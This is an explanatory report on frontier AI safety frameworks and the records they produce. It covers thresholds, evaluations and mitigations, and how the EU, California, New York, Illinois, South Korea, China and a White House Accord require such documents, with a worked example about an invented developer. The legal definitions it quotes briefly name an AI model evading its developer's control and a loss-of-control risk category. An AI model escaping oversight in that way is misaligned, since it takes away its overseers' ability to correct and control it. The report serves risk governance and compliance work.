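# Documenting risk thresholds, assessments and mitigations in frontier AI safety frameworks

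## What a safety framework is and which documents come out of it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the dangers it tests for, describes the level of danger that requires stronger protection, and commits to certain steps if a model reaches that level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

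Frameworks deal with a narrow band of harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2023) illustrated the scale of harm in the first version of its policy with thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A few developers also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery receive less emphasis.

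### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks are based on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as limiting what the model does, restricting who can use it or making it harder to steal.

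Suppose a future model could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer promises in advance to release such a model only in settings where even a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. It also promises to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. If the developer cannot provide both protections, it will not release or keep the model. These promises apply only to models with this dangerous ability.

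Such a promise appeals partly because people can support it while disagreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect early protections, and those who think it will never come can expect the promise to require little more than some testing. Test designers can also use the promise to decide what to look for. It works best where prevention is possible and the harm would come as a distinct catastrophe. For harms that build up over many small incidents, the Carnegie Endowment suggests that noticing and reacting to problems may work better than precommitment.

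### From threat model to decision

Behind each if-then promise there is a chain of reasoning, and a developer that documents its work properly leaves a record at every link.

The chain begins with a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause severe harm with a model, and by what steps. In the weapons example, the account is roughly that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier for anyone with access to it. Writing the account out also shows where someone might dispute it. For example, the model's advice matters less if tight controls on DNA synthesis and precursor chemicals would stop a novice anyway.

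The developer derives a threshold from the threat model. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger protections in place. In the Carnegie example, this is the ability to give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and "substantial" means, for instance, more than 10 percent. A risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity of harm above which the developer will not accept the risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a thousand people. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure whether a model meets them. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which Bengio and colleagues contrast with the explicit numerical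 risk thresholds used in risk management for aviation and nuclear power. Many developers also set a lower early-warning threshold that prompts closer testing or preparation before a model reaches the main threshold.

The next step is evaluation, in which developers test the model against the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and measure whether they produced a weapon more often than a control group did. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. Some are expensive, such as laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty with a harmless material. Cheaper ones, such as questions about biology and chemistry, are more common. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full capabilities with tools, prompting or further training. A model that looks incapable after little elicitation may do much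 better when testers try harder.

Quick tests are also easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but the tester learns little if it passes. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in a post explaining the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

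When a model reaches a threshold, or when the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer applies mitigations. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict access, or tighten security around the weights. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Some developers use a safety case to argue that this risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear engineering used safety cases before AI developers did.

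Residual risk differs from marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk from other available AI systems. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if a rival already sells something equally dangerous, so a record that gives only the marginal risk can make a dangerous situation look mild. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small.

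The last link in the chain is the decision to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or stop. Escalation is the process of bringing a finding to the people with the power to make that decision. The decision can come well before any launch, because developers use new models inside the company first, and sometimes only there. This internal deployment carries its own risks, since a thief can steal an unreleased model as well as a released one. Developers also go through the chain more than once. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats risk assessment as a process of many steps, with evaluations throughout a model's life.

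### The documents and their readers

The same facts can turn up in several documents, which differ in what they cover and who needs them.

| Document | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing policy for all the models in its scope | Public, staff, regulators |
| System card | One model or release: abilities, tests, safeguards | Public, customers, researchers |
| Model Report | One model: its safety and security assessment | The EU's AI Office |
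| Periodic risk report | All covered models at a given date | Public, board, staff |
| Internal decision record | One decision, with its evidence and its objections | Decision-makers, later reviewers |
| Incident report | One harmful or dangerous event | Authorities, safety staff, sometimes the public |

A developer writes its safety framework before it knows what its tests will find, and the other documents later describe what it found and did. Developers commonly publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a new model. It gives test results and some account of how they trained the model and what its limits are. A Model Report gives similar information to a regulator. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI law, submit one to the AI Office for each model the code covers.

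A system card describes one model on the day of its release. Anthropic introduced its Risk Report in February 2026 to give the overall picture that a set of system cards does not provide. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. It describes the models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The company must set out the threat models, the evidence about each model, the mitigations and how well they work, and the risk that remains from each threat. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, which a system card need not do. The first Risk Report was more than a hundred pages long.

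The internal decision record shows who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections, but outsiders rarely see it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

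Incident reports record cases in which the development or use of AI has caused harm, and some reporting schemes also cover near misses. These reports are a developer's best chance to find out whether its other documents were right. However, an *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that even leading firms with formal frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

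### From one company's policy to law

The idea came from METR, then known as ARC Evals, and from the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic worked with them and published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It loosely modelled the framework on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 was for models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a system that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its own models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. It also committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to protect them.

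A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described such policies in general terms, as specifying what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. That November, Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's policy to governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called such policies a prototype for regulation but not a substitute for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year of Anthropic's.

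The practice spread further after the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not published a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two others, IBM and Samsung, whose documents served a different purpose. Parts of the practice have also become legal duties. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice, which followed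 in 2025, gives guidance on how to meet them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to publish frameworks.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is short, and most later frameworks follow its outline. The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy. In it, the companies promise to assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. Four of their promises matter most for the records.

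- **Thresholds.** The companies will set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be intolerable. They will check whether a model has crossed one and how close it is, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
- **Mitigations.** They will describe how they choose and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
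- **Process.** They will set out what they do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and will develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below.
- **Not proceeding.** In the extreme, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

The text does not define an intolerable level of risk, so each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. A company may base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The main requirement for a threshold's form is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it. The company also judges whether the residual risk is low enough, so it could proceed in good faith with a model that outsiders would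 consider over the threshold.

The remaining promises concern accountability. The companies will assign responsibility and resources for the work and publish how they carry it out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share any withheld details with trusted actors, as appropriate. They will explain how outsiders take part in the process, "if at all". They may change their approach as the science develops if they explain why publicly.

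### Why write it down, and the main doubt

A developer that sets its threshold early does not yet know which product the threshold will delay. Once it has a finished model and a launch date, it has a strong incentive to judge the danger smaller than it had feared. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged "a temptation to make the tests too easy" at a company that both releases models and tests them. A written rule makes it easier to see when a developer gives in to that temptation, though the temptation remains.

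Some evidence suggests that such rules change what companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and nobody can say which of these safeguards they would have built without a framework.

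Publication also lets outsiders compare promises, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does for twelve developers. Companies and lawmakers can learn from early attempts too. For example, anyone about to write capability levels into a rule would benefit from knowing that Anthropic found its own levels far more ambiguous than it had expected.

The main doubt about safety frameworks is that a company can publish a careful one, fill in every record it calls for, and still have safeguards that fail. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations that report on their risk management, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concludes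 that the frameworks "have weak teeth": some still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

A company can also revise its own voluntary framework. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to hold its models to an acceptable absolute level of risk regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

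## Finding out which records are owed, to whom and by when

The EU has required safety records for the most capable models since August 2025. California has required large AI developers to have a safety framework since 1 January 2026, though they may revise it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in its own between then and 2028. These laws overlap a good deal, but they differ in who must comply, which dangers they cover and who receives the documents, so a developer has to settle those questions before it writes anything.

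### Computing power and revenue

The EU, California and South Korea all start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can calculate it in advance. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies above 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds creates these duties in the EU but not in California.

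Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must count the computing power it uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, as well as for the first training run. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it months later. The duties can also begin before a model is finished, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. The definition covers only the computing power a company itself uses, so a small firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model seems to fall outside it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

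California then sorts developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small lab in a rich corporate group therefore counts as large, and a growing company can become large on 1 January. The AI Act's rules for these models have no revenue test, so a start-up with one very big model has the same basic duties as Google. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue to the Commission that it poses none.

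These numbers may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the state legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to act for any update to take effect. The department's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites public comment on the definitions.

### "Catastrophic" and "systemic" risk

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines with numbers. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

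- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The threshold is still far lower than the scale of harm Anthropic used to illustrate catastrophe in its first policy.

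SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer arguing from marginal risk can therefore rely on this exclusion if a textbook gives the same advice, but not if only a rival's chatbot does.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological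 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

A threat model can fall under one definition but not the other. If a criminal group used a model to attack a hospital network while its own hackers directed every step, the Code's cyber category would cover the attack, but SB 53's cyberattack clause would not, because humans supervised the model throughout. Large-scale manipulation of voters could be a systemic risk under the Code, but it would count under SB 53 only if it also met one of the three conditions and the casualty or damage test. An assessment based only on SB 53's definition would therefore omit some risks that the Code covers.

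### What the EU requires, and what signing the Code changes

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate.

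The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies detail that the act lacks on safety records. It calls for two main documents, a safety framework and a Model Report. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must submit the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market, though it can have up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version.

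Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies listed by the Commission in August 2025 as having signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The act still applies to companies that don't sign. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, while non-signatories must demonstrate compliance with the act by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

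Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose those fines, which can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since then it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

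### What California requires

The biggest practical difference between the California and EU systems is who receives the disclosures. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, developers publish California's transparency reports on their websites, while the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators.

Every frontier developer in California, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.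 A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an early version to outside testers without publishing a report first.

Large developers owe two more documents. One is the framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework". The developer must publish it, and it must cover ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased weights. The act sets no quality standard for how the framework addresses these topics. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee read the bill as requiring a developer only to describe what, if anything, it does about catastrophic risks.

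The other document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The public will probably see neither, because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies of incident reports that reach legislators and the governor may have redactions. Cal OES is therefore the main outside reader of evidence about models that a company uses but has not released.

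Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no civil penalty under that clause.

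*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the act as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain the means to check it. A year after the act passed, the paper lists basic choices as still open, including which companies the act should cover and how detailed a framework should be. A developer that prepares its documents now should expect the state to define more clearly later what counts as a sufficient framework.

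### New York and Illinois follow, with changes

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of developer. Large developers have the heaviest duties and must write, publish and follow a framework. Developers must also file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents.

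New York's law differs most from California's in who enforces it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has broad powers over the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office within the department can write rules, so the details of a New York filing may still change after the law takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

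The third of these laws is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that it uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers' framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini adds that a company that becomes large near or after that later date has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it. Neither California nor New York requires a yearly independent audit.

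Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states anyway. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Each view is partly right. A developer can probably use one framework in all three states, since the core requirements are so close, but it cannot merge its filings in the same way, because they go to different agencies from different dates, and only Illinois requires an auditor's report.

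The federal government has threatened the state laws but has not displaced them. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the effort to meet legal hurdles. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but an executive order is not an act of Congress. A developer that stopped filing because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

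### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company whose system passes the computing threshold set by government decree, 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) is much smaller than Europe's, and for these safety duties it applies only after a company defies a corrective order. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

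China's best-known national document on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is guidance. A national standards committee issued it in 2024 and released a second version in September 2025. The second version discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it does not oblige companies to publish thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 that is closer to Western frameworks, with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Binding measures in force since August 2023 require a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Those filings are largely about content and data, so they would not replace a record of catastrophic risk.

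### The White House Accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what records a participant owes.

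The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and two pages long. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out, so the Accord is not limited to some future machine. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

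1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
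4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The list gives no deadline for an auditor to finish.

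Each company sets its own January standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, with no deadline. Most of the resulting records will stay inside the companies, and their main reader will be the board committee. The roadmap is the only item a company must announce. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

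A signatory that breaks its Accord commitments could still violate California's SB 53. If it copies its Accord controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state can penalise it for not following them. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could include a careless public claim of compliance with the Accord.

### The instruments side by side

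The table gives the position in early December 2026. It includes the Seoul commitments of 2024, which still stand as voluntary promises.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Main documents and recipients | First deadline | Penalty and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Notification to the Commission; technical file for the AI Office on request; public summary of training data; incident reports | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
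| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office | Framework within four weeks of notification; Model Report by market launch | No fines of its own; a route to compliance with the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Public framework and transparency reports; internal-use summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers; in force |
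| New York RAISE Act | Two tiers, close to California's | Public framework; disclosures and incident reports to the state | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation; signed, not yet in force |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers; most duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosures to the state; public framework and transparency reports; independent audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force |
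| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Results of risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won after a defied order; in force, with a grace period on fines |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers and users of AI in general | None required | None | Guidance since September 2025 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Public roadmap; internal standards; reports to a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No penalty; voluntary |
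| Seoul commitments | Twenty signatories | Public safety framework | February 2025 | No penalty; voluntary |

### Why Anthropic keeps separate compliance documents

A company could try to meet all these demands with one framework or, as Anthropic chose to do, use separate documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe what it thinks good practice should be, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

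SB 53 is a strong reason for the split. A large developer can be fined for departing from its own framework, so each added promise is a possible violation. The Responsible Scaling Policy's recommendations for the whole industry would be out of place in a document that the attorney general can enforce. A policy built around a company's own definition of catastrophe also will not exactly match California's threshold of 50 casualties or the EU's inclusion of harm to fundamental rights.

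Someone who finds a commitment in a company's voluntary policy has to check whether it also appears in the compliance document, because California can penalise the company for failing to follow a commitment only if it is in that document. A company could therefore use bold language in the voluntary policy and cautious language in the compliance document. SB 53 limits this somewhat, since its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

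### A worked example: an invented developer just over the line

Tarnwood is an invented company in San Francisco whose main concern is cyberattacks. It plans to release a new model in the United States and the EU on 15 March 2027. The first stage of training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning will add 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. That is just above California's threshold and eleven times the EU's. Tarnwood's revenue was $410 million in 2025 and reaches $520 million in 2026. The company has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code but not the White House Accord.

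Tarnwood's first duty arises in Europe, long before the launch. It knows from its training plan that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission start then. California treats it as an ordinary frontier developer through 2026 and as a large one from 1 January 2027, when 2026 becomes the previous calendar year. SB 53 gives a newly large company no grace period, so its framework should be online that day. Tarnwood owes the following:

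1. **Notification to the European Commission**, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the EU line.
2. **Safety framework to the AI Office**, which it must confirm within four weeks of the notification and send within five business days after that.
3. **Frontier AI framework on its own website**, for California from 1 January 2027. New York requires a published framework from the same date, and Illinois from 2028.
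4. **Filings with New York and Illinois**, whose disclosure duties both begin on 1 January 2027.
5. **Internal-use risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services**, every three months from the start of 2027 unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
6. **Transparency report on its website**, by 15 March 2027, with the risk summaries that a large developer must include. Its system card can serve.
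7. **Model Report to the AI Office**, also by 15 March.
8. **The rest of the EU file**, by the same date: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, the public summary of training data and the mandate for its EU representative.
9. **Notice to safety staff of their whistleblower rights** under SB 53, along with an anonymous internal channel for their reports.
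10. **Independent audit report for Illinois**, under a yearly duty that starts on 1 January 2028.

Tarnwood will also owe reports if a serious incident happens. It can save work by writing one cyberattack assessment that uses the EU's wider definition, then marking the part to use in California, which covers attacks the model carries out without human oversight. Three percent of its revenue is $15.6 million, so its maximum EU fine is about €15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

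Small changes in the figures would shorten the California part of the list. With $490 million in revenue, Tarnwood would not owe the California framework, the risk summaries or the quarterly filings, only the basic transparency report, incident reports and the notice to staff. If it cut reinforcement learning enough to bring the total down to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not apply to the model. Neither change would shorten the European part of the list.

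## Writing a threshold that can be checked

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both leave developers to choose their own thresholds. Tarnwood, an invented company, therefore has to write one for cyberattacks before it publishes its framework on 1 January 2027. A threshold is checkable if someone outside the team could apply the written rule to the test results and reach the same answer as the developer. "Dangerous cyber capabilities" is too vague for this, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same results showed that the model had reached that level, and one who wanted to launch on schedule would probably decide that it had not.

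### Capability, risk and outcome

A developer first has to choose what the threshold measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two types of threshold that developers use in sequence. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds protection. The developer then applies an acceptable-deployment threshold (also called an outcome or residual-risk threshold) to decide whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further.

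Tarnwood's capability threshold might be that the model can take over a hospital's computer network unaided. Its outcome threshold might be that, with filters and account checks in place, criminals are not significantly more likely to succeed in such an attack. Tarnwood can test the capability in a laboratory, but the outcome also depends on who has access, how well the safeguards hold and how well hospitals defend themselves. Meta, for example, assigns a level to a model for a proposed setting, so a model that is acceptable behind the company's own interface might not be acceptable as a free download.

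A risk threshold puts a number on the harm itself. The usual measure is expected harm, the likelihood of each scenario multiplied by its severity and then added up:

Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of a scenario in a given year and s is the damage it would do. Suppose Tarnwood considers three scenarios: a 10 percent chance of a $50 million ransomware attack, a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion attack on a chain of hospitals, and a 0.01 percent chance of a $200 billion attack on the power grid. Multiplying p by s gives $5 million, $20 million and $20 million, for a total expected harm of $45 million a year. Nobody has the data to tell whether the chance of the grid attack is 0.01 percent or 0.1 percent, but at 0.1 percent the total would be $225 million.

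This is the main reason few developers state such numbers. Nuclear engineers can draw on long records of how often components fail. Risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion. The models also have far more uses than a reactor, and some users are trying to cause harm. Public relations is probably another reason, since a company that publishes a risk threshold is stating how many deaths it will accept.

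Adding up expected harm can also hide the risk of catastrophe, because a thousand small frauds and one collapsed power grid could give the same total. A developer worried about catastrophe can instead limit the yearly probability of any event above a certain size. Governments have already defined some of these sizes. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The developer would still have to choose the probability.

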